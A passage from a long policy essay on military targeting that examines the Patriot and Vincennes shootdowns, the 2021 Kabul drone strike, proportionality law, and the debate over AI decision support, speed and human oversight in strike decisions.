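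Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. Psychologists call this kind of excessive reliance automation bias.

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed along a commercial air route while transmitting a civilian code, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

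The Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, described a longer chain of errors than popular summaries, which often say that the crew misread their screens. One sailor reported that the airliner was sending a military identification code. The ship's recordings did not show this, and the sailor may have picked up the code from another aircraft near Bandar Abbas airport, which military planes also used. Another crew member then called out that the plane was descending, although the system showed it climbing. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to distort the data without realising it, and called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain, Will Rogers, relied mainly on what the crew told him. According to the inquiry, he might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source of information.

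Rogers had also been fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had not answered repeated radio warnings. The inquiry found that about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers learning of a possible threat and the decision to fire. Someone in the control room said the plane might be a commercial flight. Rogers acknowledged the remark, but nobody followed it up.

A nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same plane with its own equipment, and its captain, David Carlson, correctly judged that the plane was not a threat. Carlson kept quiet, and said afterwards that he had supposed the more advanced ship knew something he did not.

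The Vincennes crew might not have shot down Flight 655 if they had trusted their machine more, and the Patriot crew might not have shot down the Tornado if they had trusted theirs less. A general instruction to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would therefore have helped in at most one of the two cases. Both crews needed someone to compare what they believed with another source. On the Vincennes, reading the altitude twice, a few seconds apart, would have shown that the plane was climbing. The Patriot crew had no equally quick check and would have needed better communications or a few more seconds.

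### Kabul, 2021: hours of watching

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. American forces had intelligence that another attack might involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. They spent about eight hours following one driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation.

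The strike cell interpreted ordinary parts of Ahmadi's working day as preparations for a bombing. His car stopped at a building that analysts associated with the Islamic State, and men loaded it with containers that analysts took for explosives. The containers appear to have held water. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. His recommendations included adding people to strike cells whose job is to challenge assumptions.

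Watching a driver for longer can make a team surer that he is a bomber without making it more accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of his being a bomber is 1 in 50 at the start, so the odds are 1 to 49. The team then makes eight observations and judges each to be twice as likely if he is a bomber as if he is not. The odds double eight times, to 256 to 49, which is a probability of 84%. But if an aid worker would be just as likely to make the same stops and load the same containers, none of the observations is evidence either way, and the probability is still 2%.

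The team could have learned more by looking for evidence that would distinguish an aid worker from a bomber, such as who owned the building where the car stopped or whether any aid organisation recognised the vehicle. Said also found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss unless a viewer was looking for one. CNN reported that the CIA had warned of civilians, possibly including children, but only when the missile was seconds from impact. If so, as in Belgrade, someone outside the strike cell noticed what the people inside it had missed, but the warning came too late.

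Agreement between several sources can mislead people. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos commanded a Ranger platoon. Twenty hours in, intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

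Even if all those reports were accurate, the intercepts could not confirm that the people in the rifle scopes were the people on the radio. The enemy may have been approaching, and the snipers and machine gunners may both have seen people moving, but two teams watching the same figures might easily make the same mistake about them. Ramos thinks software that could flag contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting a machine make the decision.

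### When a doubt should hold up a strike

A longer delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because new information was about to arrive. More time would not have helped in Belgrade unless somebody had used it to find out where the embassy or the directorate was. The CIA worked out the coordinates more than three weeks before the attack, and the officer with the doubt had three days. In Kabul, hours of extra watching seem to have made the error worse.

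In the Belgrade case and on the USS Sides, people had independent information but could not stop the strikes or did not try. Objections can also go unspoken. As Baker recounts, Lindsay later watched a special operations task force choose targets in Iraq and found that it had more means of building a case against someone than of checking it. Staff became reluctant to ask whether a target was a potential ally, because producing targets was how they took part in the hunt.

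The phone call to Naples suggests a modest rule. If anyone raises a specific doubt about the location of a fixed target, the strike is postponed for a day unless somebody can resolve the doubt. A fixed target, such as an office building, will still be there the next day. If staff had raised such doubts about 5% of the 900 targets in the Kosovo campaign, 45 strikes would have been delayed by a day. That seems a small delay to accept to avoid attacking an embassy, although officers would have to be able to invoke the rule before the aircraft took off, or have a reliable way to recall the aircraft.

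The same rule would have much worse consequences when the target moves. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, says that early in the Afghanistan war every bomb needed approval from the four-star general in charge of the region. He says the restrictions led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. Nobody can answer that, and Garlasco's 50 misses are a reason to doubt that the strike would have succeeded. Still, passing up the chance may have led to more deaths, though Deptula describes a policy restriction rather than a reviewer with contrary information.

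These cases can't show how often doubt prevents a mistake, because a wrong strike kills people and sometimes leads to an inquiry, while an objection that stops one may leave only a log entry. The harm from wrongly stopping a strike is just as hard to trace.

In Lindsay's history of American drone campaigns, the Obama administration added layers of oversight to control errors, and civilian casualty rates rose when the Trump administration cut back this oversight. The fighting and other conditions also changed between the two administrations, so the cuts may not explain the whole increase. Reviewers in *Roundtable XII-9* (Grauer, Biddle and colleagues, 2021) question whether the book's cases do much more than illustrate Lindsay's theory, and Lindsay presents the work as conjecture rather than proof. Still, the drone record is some evidence that the extra reviews did more than delay strikes.

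## Legal and moral judgements that a number cannot settle

The strikes in Belgrade and Kabul were based on factual mistakes, which better information could have prevented. But a commander who has every fact right can still face the harder question of whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with what the strike would achieve.

### One estimate, four different strikes

In the earlier example of the warehouse across the road from the clinic, suppose an analyst estimates that the bomb will kill four civilians outside the building (the numbers are invented). The analyst leaves out the eight men inside because the target folder describes them as a rocket crew.

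The strike could end the rocket fire on the port if it kills the armed group's only trained crew, but the firing would probably resume the next day if the group has ten more. Analysts might be 95% sure that the men are a rocket crew, or only 60% sure, with a 40% chance that they are labourers moving flour. If they are labourers, the strike gains nothing and kills 12 civilians instead of four.

With that risk included, the average number of civilian deaths is 4.4 in the first case (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 12) and 7.2 in the second (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12).

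| What the strike would achieve | 95% sure the men are a rocket crew | 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| End the rocket fire | 4.4 deaths on average, very likely a large gain | 7.2 deaths on average, perhaps a large gain |
| Stop it for a day | 4.4 deaths on average, very likely a small gain | 7.2 deaths on average, perhaps a small gain |

The collateral damage estimate is four in all these cases. Most people would probably reject the strike at the bottom right, and many would accept the one at the top left. At 60%, the commander may not reach the question of proportionality, because Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

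Arithmetic can roughly account for doubt about who is inside, but it can't determine how many civilian deaths one day without rocket fire would justify. A command could invent a rate, such as two lives for each such day, and software could then sort thousands of strikes in seconds. But whoever chose that rate would have made the moral judgement, perhaps years earlier and without knowing that the clinic existed.

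*Unreliable Protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested proportionality decisions by legal and moral experts, military officers and laypeople. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the sample included 289 academics from 11 countries and 234 officers. Unlike the laypeople, the experts and officers responded well to the factors that ought to matter, but they did not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the experiment, concludes that this disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. The Jerusalem Post's *IDI study reveals* reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones.

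In another experiment, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*) also found that the relevant facts affected how 331 lawyers and legal academics judged targeted killings, so proportionality judgements are not arbitrary. Experts seem to move in the same direction when the facts change, but they disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive, so what happens to the people near the warehouse may depend on which officer is on duty.

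*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that military AI is already making the law of targeting more mechanical and more objective. A reasonable argument for using a formula to judge strikes is that two commanders who used it would at least treat the same strike alike. But if the formula undervalued civilian lives, everyone who used it would make the same mistake.

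### How an estimate can replace a judgement

Dorsey, a legal scholar, thinks that decision support tools encourage commanders to treat proportionality as a calculation. The habit is older than AI. During the Vietnam War, the US military scored hamlets on measures such as enemy presence and government control, using subjective and sometimes manipulated data. It later used computer models of bomb damage, as well as casualty cut-off values that it dropped from its doctrine in 2018. Decision support tools continue the trend by producing more figures, more quickly.

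Commanders may anchor on the software's estimate, staying close to the first number they see. A commander who has read an estimate of four civilian casualties may raise it only slightly when a new report mentions evening appointments at the clinic, even though a fresh assessment would have produced a much higher figure. Commanders may also assume that the software has considered everything relevant, and with enough repetition they may get out of practice at making the assessment themselves. The resulting strike could break the law even though the software's output appears to justify it.

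If strikes expected to kill more than five civilians need higher approval, for example, all four versions of the warehouse strike fall below the limit. The limit is meant only to determine who decides, but a busy staff could easily read "below the limit" as "acceptable".

Dorsey also sees proportionality as a last safeguard, which matters only if some civilian harm remains likely after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. Somebody has to ask whether using a smaller bomb or striking later would reduce the number of deaths before asking whether four are excessive. A tool that reports an acceptable figure at the outset may make it seem unnecessary to look for such precautions.

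International lawyers judge the decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. An honest mistake can pass this test, but sincerity alone isn't enough. A commander who uses software still has to understand what the estimate includes, look at other available information and reconsider if the situation changes. The treaty also covers injuries and damage to civilian property, so a count of deaths is incomplete. Dorsey would include mental harm, displacement and lost livelihoods. Dorsey also wants officers to train by comparing past cases, including what staff expected before a strike and what happened. Above all, the commander must be able to explain why this much harm is acceptable for this much advantage, and citing the number four doesn't explain that.

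The standard's weakness is its vagueness. If experts disagree as widely as the experiments suggest, a reasonable commander could either approve or refuse many strikes, and the standard may catch only extreme cases.

Dorsey accepts that decision support can help to protect civilians. The warning about computation is based mainly on the history of military metrics and general findings about how people use machines, rather than on observed proportionality decisions. An estimate worked out by hand can also anchor a commander's judgement, but software produces estimates in greater volume and at greater speed, and often makes it harder to find out where a figure came from.

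### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, holds that people must make the legal decisions. It stated this in observations published with *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. Commanders may use software to identify targets or estimate damage, but they remain responsible for deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the harm would be excessive. The ICRC thinks relying on a single system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all the available information.

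One concern is that a tool may merge steps that separate people used to carry out. An analyst might once have told the commander that men in a warehouse were probably a rocket crew but could be labourers, and a weapons specialist would then have estimated the casualties. If software combines both assessments into a recommendation to strike, the commander can only decide whether to trust the recommendation.

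The ICRC advises slowing down when speed would prevent a proper look at the evidence. It cites US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties, which recommends "tactical patience", meaning deliberately slowing an operation. The ICRC wants armed forces to design and use their tools so that people can understand the output, challenge it, check it against another source, and have time to deliberate.

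It doesn't specify how much time is enough. An hour's wait at the warehouse might show whether the men are carrying rockets or sacks. The wait could also improve the moral judgement if someone used it to point out that the army could bring its supplies in by road, which would make an open port less valuable.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. They argue that a system could correctly identify enemy fighters as lawful targets and still miss a moral reason not to attack them, because nobody can write down every such reason in advance. They think people with good character, training and experience can still use opaque systems responsibly. But if nobody can state the rules behind good judgement, it is also hard to check whether a particular officer has it.

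### What the lawyer asks

In the strike cell, some of this judgement falls to a military lawyer. Todd Huntley, the former Navy lawyer who wrote the Lawfare article, says his job was often "nothing more than asking questions". He asked how recent the intelligence was, how reliable the source was, what connected the person or building to the enemy, and why the analyst thought so. He pressed staff for "specific and articulable facts" and found that making them explain their reasoning either exposed gaps or confirmed the analysis.

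A former officer told the New York Times that a car driving miles from friendly forces could in some cases become a target under a broad reading of self-defence. Huntley would want more intelligence first, such as whether anyone had intercepted a conversation suggesting that the occupants were fighters on their way to an attack, and whether the car had just left a known bomb factory or had carried fighters to the front before.

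The lawyer also asks why the specialists chose a particular weapon, whether another would achieve the commander's aim with less harm, and what further precautions are feasible. In the warehouse case, the answers could reduce the doubt about the eight men, clarify what killing them would achieve, or lower the estimate of four deaths. The lawyer can then advise whether the remaining harm seems lawful.

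Lawyers don't approve targets and can't veto them, and Huntley warns that a lawyer's presence does not guarantee a lawful strike. They also shouldn't replace the opinions of intelligence or weapons experts with their own. Their influence depends on knowing the operation well enough to ask useful questions, so Huntley says they have to attend the planning meetings and sit on the operations floor. A lawyer who arrives moments before the launch, or receives a legal justification drafted by software, may not know what is missing. Lawyers may also press a point less hard if they fear for their jobs, which became less secure when the Pentagon dismissed senior military lawyers in 2025.

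The lawyer's role is weakest in self-defence strikes. The officer on the ground may have the authority to call in a strike without a formal collateral damage estimate, and the lawyer is usually in the distant operations centre that coordinates the aircraft.

Huntley's main recommendation is that commanders make reducing civilian harm an explicit objective at the start of a campaign. The staff will then take it into account when they choose targets and weapons, and a lawyer who asks for a smaller bomb would be helping the commander achieve a stated aim.

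### Calm, orderly killing

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz (2023) think the danger goes beyond bad legal decisions. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, they argue that systematic, unemotional killing weakens moral restraint. They accept that armies need organisation, but object to violence governed by classification, calculation and optimisation, which they see as inherent in autonomous weapons.

Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes by which people lose their inhibitions against mass violence. The first is authorisation. When an authority approves an act, the person carrying it out may feel that they haven't really made a decision. Renic and Schwarz think people can treat a computer as the authority, because it seems more rational than they are and few of them understand it. The second is routinisation, which divides killing into repeated tasks.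 People concentrate on doing each task well, and have fewer occasions to ask whether they should be doing it at all. The third is dehumanisation. An intelligence source quoted in the article says that analysts in the American drone programme came to use the word "selector" for a hunted person instead of the person's name. Kelman thought these processes dehumanise the killers too, by taking away their sense of making choices.

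This gives friction a moral purpose as well as a practical one. Unresolved doubt about who someone is can lead an analyst to think about that person's life. The scholar John Emery, whom Renic and Schwarz cite, calls such moments "meaningful inefficiencies".

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, extend the argument to decision support. Israel's Gospel system proposed targets in Gaza far faster than was previously possible, while a team that included lawyers still made the decisions. Renic and Schwarz doubted that this was an adequate safeguard, because the operators were unlikely to know what data the system used or how anyone measured its success, and people under time pressure tend to favour action. They argue that targeting requires a commitment to restraint, which a human in the process may not have.

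Renic and Schwarz's historical examples include colonial warfare, the Nazi camps and the Vietnam War, though they stress that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide. These cases don't separate the effects of the method from those of the aim. American commanders in Vietnam rewarded high body counts, and an equally bureaucratic system that rewarded low civilian casualties might have encouraged restraint. Renic and Schwarz also say that Israel had openly abandoned a more restrictive approach to targeting, so policy may explain much of the killing in Gaza.

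The drone programme is a closer comparison. Barack Obama said its machinery had become "too easy" and that he had to impose reforms to remind people that it was not target practice. His account supports the warning about routine, but it also suggests that leaders can tighten a system that has become lax. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge many accounts of drone crews who felt close to the people they watched and suffered psychological strain. They say the dehumanisation occurs mainly at the level of policy.

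### Anger, limits and legal approval

Soldiers acting on emotion also kill civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines would not seek revenge or become angry or scared, according to Paul Scharre (quoted in Article 36's *War criminality*, 2022). The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) adds bias and exhaustion to these human failings, and expects autonomous weapons eventually to follow the law of war better than soldiers do.

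In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply that the law was written for flawed humans, who can understand what killing someone means. They also call Heller's optimism an article of faith. Heller had based one claim about machine vision on a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that companies' claims need scrutiny but insists that the question is empirical. In Heller's view, an army should use an autonomous weapon only where it would obey the law at least as well as soldiers. Weapons might meet that standard soon in the air or at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. Heller asks what the moral objection to using such a weapon would be if it killed fewer civilians.

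For many targeting decisions, this is a strong reply. Legal categories often depend on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands, and a machine might learn to recognise these more reliably than a frightened soldier. But an image can't show whether four deaths are excessive. Better software could save the men in the warehouse by showing that they were labourers. If they were a rocket crew, someone would still have to decide how much harm to the people outside was acceptable. The comparison with frightened soldiers also fits a crew under attack, like the one on the Vincennes, better than a targeting board, whose members may be far from the fighting.

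Heller also treats decision support as an open question. These systems may distort people's choices or help them find lawful targets more accurately, but an accurate system does no good if its users wrongly ignore it.

Numerical limits have also restrained commanders. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Casualties, Drones, Airstrikes and the Perils of Policy* criticises a US administration for going beyond what the law requires by prohibiting strikes that could cause any civilian casualties and demanding "near certainty" from targeting staff. In some operations, the old casualty cut-off was zero, which would have sent all four versions of the warehouse strike to a more senior officer.

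A limit that low is the kind of "forcing mechanism" that Sarah Holewinski wanted, but a high limit can have the opposite effect. American forces reportedly used a cut-off of 30 during the invasion of Iraq, which would have left the decision on all four strikes to the original commander. Whether a limit restrains anyone therefore depends on who sets it and what happens when a strike exceeds it.

Involving lawyers doesn't necessarily restrain a commander. Platform's *Law and Urban Warfare* describes how American commanders brought lawyers into the war room in 1991 to help launch the war against Iraq. The lawyers checked the target folders to make sure each strike was lawful, at least under American interpretations of the law. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, a former Israeli military lawyer recalls that in the 1990s it was unheard of for lawyers to attend operational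 planning meetings, but says the armed forces now "cannot move without them".

That dependence could give lawyers the power to stop a bad strike, but it also makes their approval useful to a commander who has already decided to attack. Heller defends the law of war as the best available restraint but accepts that it authorises as much violence as it prevents. An honest lawyer may correctly advise that a strike is legal when a more cautious commander would have refused it. The number of lawyers in a strike cell is therefore a poor measure of restraint. It would be more useful to know how often their questions led commanders to change or cancel a strike.

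## The case for faster targeting and automated checks

The number of strikes that lawyers changed or cancelled measures only part of the effect of their questions. Officers who want faster targeting would also count the missile launchers that drove away during the discussion, and the people later killed by missiles fired from them.

### What delay can cost

Launcher crews try to move soon after firing because the launch reveals their position. If staff take longer to approve a strike than the crew take to leave, the bomb hits an empty field and the launcher can fire again the next day.

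Slow warnings also endanger a military's own people. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command claimed that during the Iran war, AI cut the time needed to get threat warnings to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 100 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so under the old system a crew might have flown over a missile battery before hearing about it.

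A large war would also produce more targets than the present system could handle, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The head of the British Army wants a single brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a force of several divisions. Such an army has at least 40 headquarters worth attacking, and one of them recently had 170 drone crews. One European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. NATO's targeting staff can handle only a small number of targets, according to *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power.

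Several practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that Britain's enemies don't feel bound by the same rules, so slowing down to satisfy legal and ethical safeguards creates an unacceptable risk on the battlefield. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, and that an enemy who removes the person from the cycle could act many times faster. But the article limits this argument to particular kinds of decision and begins with cyber defence, where fewer lives are directly at stake.

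The Department of War (2026) is blunter in its AI strategy, a January memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He tells commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not behave quite as people intend. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he wants AI agents to help with everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes.

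However, most of the memorandum is about how quickly the department adopts AI, and it gives no evidence about how long a commander should spend on a target. An army could install a new tool within a month and still use it to examine targets slowly.

### Where minutes matter

A crew facing an incoming missile may have a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew in Kuwait believed it had. No board could meet in that time, so people have to set the conditions for firing beforehand. Automated air defences can apply such conditions fairly well because they work within narrow limits, usually against objects in open sky.

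*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, warns against extending the arrangement to cities. Older air-defence systems caused tragic accidents, but investigators could work out afterwards what the software had done. Engineers train newer machine-learning systems instead of programming every rule, and can't reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike the training data. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in a street where a figure at a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot.

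Fixed sites are at the other extreme. Former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that the United States compiles its lists of such targets over decades, and that reviewers recheck them in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. As in the Belgrade case, pausing to resolve a doubt will rarely do any harm.

On the first day of a war, planners may reasonably want to hit hundreds of fixed sites at once, before the enemy can move aircraft and launchers out of them. This requires many target files to be ready at the same time, but staff can check them in the preceding months. If one file is doubtful, the commander can leave that site out of the first wave and attack the rest.

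Mobile launchers are the hard case because minutes matter, but there may also be time for a person to think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launcher stays put for 15 minutes after firing. A report takes 10 minutes to reach the staff, they review it for 5, and their missile takes 4 to arrive, so the launcher escapes. If software delivers the report in 1 minute, the staff can review it for 9 minutes instead of 5 and still hit the launcher with a minute to spare.

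The faster cockpit warnings also saved time by delivering information sooner. Evidence that AI speeds up an operation therefore does not show that removing a reviewer would help. That depends on which step was slow, and advocates of speed often quote only the total time.

### More information than people can read

Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, supports using AI to help select targets because people can't keep up with the information that sensors collect. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Votel recalls that his command often left a lot of information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. Some of that unread information might have saved lives, for example by showing that a target was a school.

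The claim is convincing but incomplete, because software that processes all the available intelligence also processes the errors in it. In the Lawfare podcast *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that anyone does much vetting of raw intelligence before it enters these systems. Users hope that the software will pick out the useful information.

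Software can also plan faster than a human staff. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI tool produced plans in less than a minute, and evaluators rated 97% of them as viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were rated viable. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and "viable" meant that a plan could work with the fuel and forces available, so a plan to bomb the wrong building could still be rated viable.

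Advocates of automation tend to overlook the option of hiring more people. Giving each of 3,000 targets a day an hour of one person's attention would take 375 people working eight-hour shifts, far fewer than worked on targeting in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The best objection is that an enemy with long-range missiles can find and destroy a large headquarters. *The Machine Staff* favours smaller staffs that can disperse, though it warns that a headquarters with too few experts may cope badly when it loses some of them.

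Quicker decisions might not produce many more useful strikes. Tollast and colleagues point out that radio signals can reveal hundreds of possible targets, some of them decoys, and that staff then need a drone or satellite to confirm what is there. Those sensors will be in demand elsewhere. Some evidence from Ukraine also suggests that the hunt for drone crews can divert sensors from more important targets, such as supply depots. An army that approved 3,000 strikes a day might wear the enemy down without defeating it.

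The historical evidence for faster targeting is modest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges the American sensor campaign in Laos mildly successful at best, and notes that by the end of the Cold War NATO still lacked conclusive evidence that systematic targeting achieved concrete effects. Speed may still help against a launcher about to fire, but this record weakens the argument that more targets mean a better chance of winning.

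### Moving deliberation into design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, accepts that people should decide which risks to take but thinks they should do so long before the strike. In the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* (2026), he argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct a military system, because the person is under stress, has little time and often has no more information than the software.

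Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van approaching after intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. They look at its route, its timing and whether it behaves like other local traffic. If such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a programmer could in principle put them into a model. Santoro doesn't think a soldier's intuition should decide who dies if it is shaped by fear or exhaustion.

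Any rule for when to fire will sometimes let a bomb through or kill a family. Santoro wants commanders to decide in advance how to weigh those errors, through doctrine and rules of engagement. Suppose they judge that destroying a civilian van is nine times as bad as missing a bomber. If *p* is the probability that the van carries a bomb, the expected harm is 9(1 − *p*) from firing and *p* from holding fire. Firing does less harm only when *p* is above 90%. Designers can apply that threshold to every van, whereas one tired crew might fire at 60% and another might hold fire at 95%.

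The strength of deciding the ratio early is that people can argue about it properly when they aren't afraid for their lives, and lawyers can object before a possible target appears. But the threshold protects civilians only if the software's estimate of *p* is accurate, and the estimate may be least accurate in unfamiliar situations. Feldstein says that during Maven's development, models that succeeded 70% of the time in places like Afghanistan fell below 30% in densely forested places like the Philippines. Newer models may do better, but an enemy will keep changing its camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting picked up less than half of targets because the rest were hidden.

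Santoro anticipates this objection and asks why one person under pressure would do better with a case that is too new for a model trained on extensive data. His question is hard to answer when a crew has seconds to decide and nothing to look at except the same screen. A person with a few minutes could, for example, phone a nearby patrol or decide that the case is strange enough to wait. Designers could program a system to wait as well, but it would have to detect that the situation was unfamiliar, and a badly trained model may be confident when it is wrong.

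Under Santoro's scheme, operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a change in the pattern of attacks, instead of approving each strike. That could catch a large fault but would be slow to catch a smaller one. Suppose the share of wrong strikes doubles from 2% to 4%. The chance of at least two errors in the next 50 strikes would be 60%, compared with 26% if nothing had changed. An operator who saw two errors could not be sure of a fault, and would learn of them only if somebody found out who had been in the vans.

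Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and Santoro would address accountability by extending those distinctions to the engineers who build a system and the officials who buy it. That seems fair in principle, although many of the engineers work for private companies, outside any chain of command.

A more immediate difficulty is that armies may shorten the early testing as well as the final review, which would reduce deliberation rather than move it earlier. Santoro's argument depends on careful testing, yet Hegseth's memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they hold up experiments or deployment. It also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any such requirement not set by statute. If a new model arrives every few months and goes into service within 30 days, testers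 would have to keep checking whether the old thresholds still work.

### Rechecking every target

Software might also make checks that staff never had time for. On the morning of an attack, a program could compare every proposed target with new satellite images, online maps and local websites, and check the thousandth as carefully as the first. Albergotti reports that under the usual American practice, human reviewers who noticed something odd about a target would send its images for computer analysis. Automated rechecking would reverse that order, with software checking every target and people examining the ones it flagged.

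The strike on the school in Minab is the obvious argument for automated checks. The school had its own website, and Albergotti thinks a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that targeting experts hope automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could prevent similar mistakes. Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, according to Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*.

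The value of an automated check depends on the data it uses. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed targets, 20 were wrong, and 6 of those errors could not be detected from the military database. A program that used only that database would miss those 6 however often it ran. Suppose another program uses outside sources, detects 80% of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 correct targets. Staff would have 65 files to examine, 16 of them wrong, and 4 wrong targets would remain among the 935 unflagged files.

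If people still read the unflagged files and caught 60% of the remaining errors, one or two would get through. If they treated a missing flag as clearance, all 4 would get through, which is still fewer than the 8 that a single human reviewer missed in the original example. Refusing the software would be hard to justify on these numbers, but they are invented, and nobody has published the real detection rates.

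Outside sources can also be incomplete or wrong. A village clinic may have no website, and an enemy could register a false school at a missile depot. The false school would probably take up only some staff time, because a flag leads to a second look, but the clinic would go unflagged unless recent images showed what it was.

AI can also put new errors into the record. Keating cites a CNN report that an American analyst using AI wrongly concluded that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were in the air before anyone found the mistake. A checking program that treated such a conclusion as new evidence would make a false target look better supported, much as circular reporting did in Belgrade. Hamre's proposal to record in each file how the analyst found the building would also help, if it were extended to every fact in the file.

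Planners of Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, want legal and ethical checks to "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards inherently slow a process. They do compared with having no check, but an automated search of the no-strike list could still be much faster than a manual one. The planners' principle becomes dangerous when a check turns up something that only a slow enquiry can resolve, because the check achieves nothing unless someone accepts the delay.

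### Which judgements should stay human

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts much of the case for speed but still wants people to make some of the decisions. He thinks Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight and use AI at full pace. A thousand strikes in a day leaves about 86 seconds for each decision (more if staff work in parallel), and existing reviews were not designed for that pace. He wants governments to redesign oversight, partly with AI, and he wants allies to agree, before the new systems are fully in place, which judgements people will still make.

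Summers's clearest candidate comes from British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. He imagines a senior enemy commander in a compound near a site of great cultural importance. The strike would be lawful, but the commander is secretly discussing a ceasefire, and an attack would almost certainly end the talks. The commander then prepares to leave for an unknown destination.

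Here the time pressure is real, and Santoro's early deliberation can't supply the answer. Officers who wrote the rules months ago could not have known about the talks, and the software would not have that information either if only a few diplomats knew. The rules could still require a call to a senior official before any strike on an enemy leader. Early deliberation is therefore valuable for settling whom to ask, but someone has to weigh the particular case when it arises.

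Summers would also use AI to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Devil's advocates did little to open minds in Nemeth's experiments, so a program that found a new fact, such as a school's website, might have more effect than one that only raised objections. Summers acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. He also insists on systems that investigators can audit, since the inquiry into the Kabul strike depended on reconstructing what the analysts had seen and assumed.

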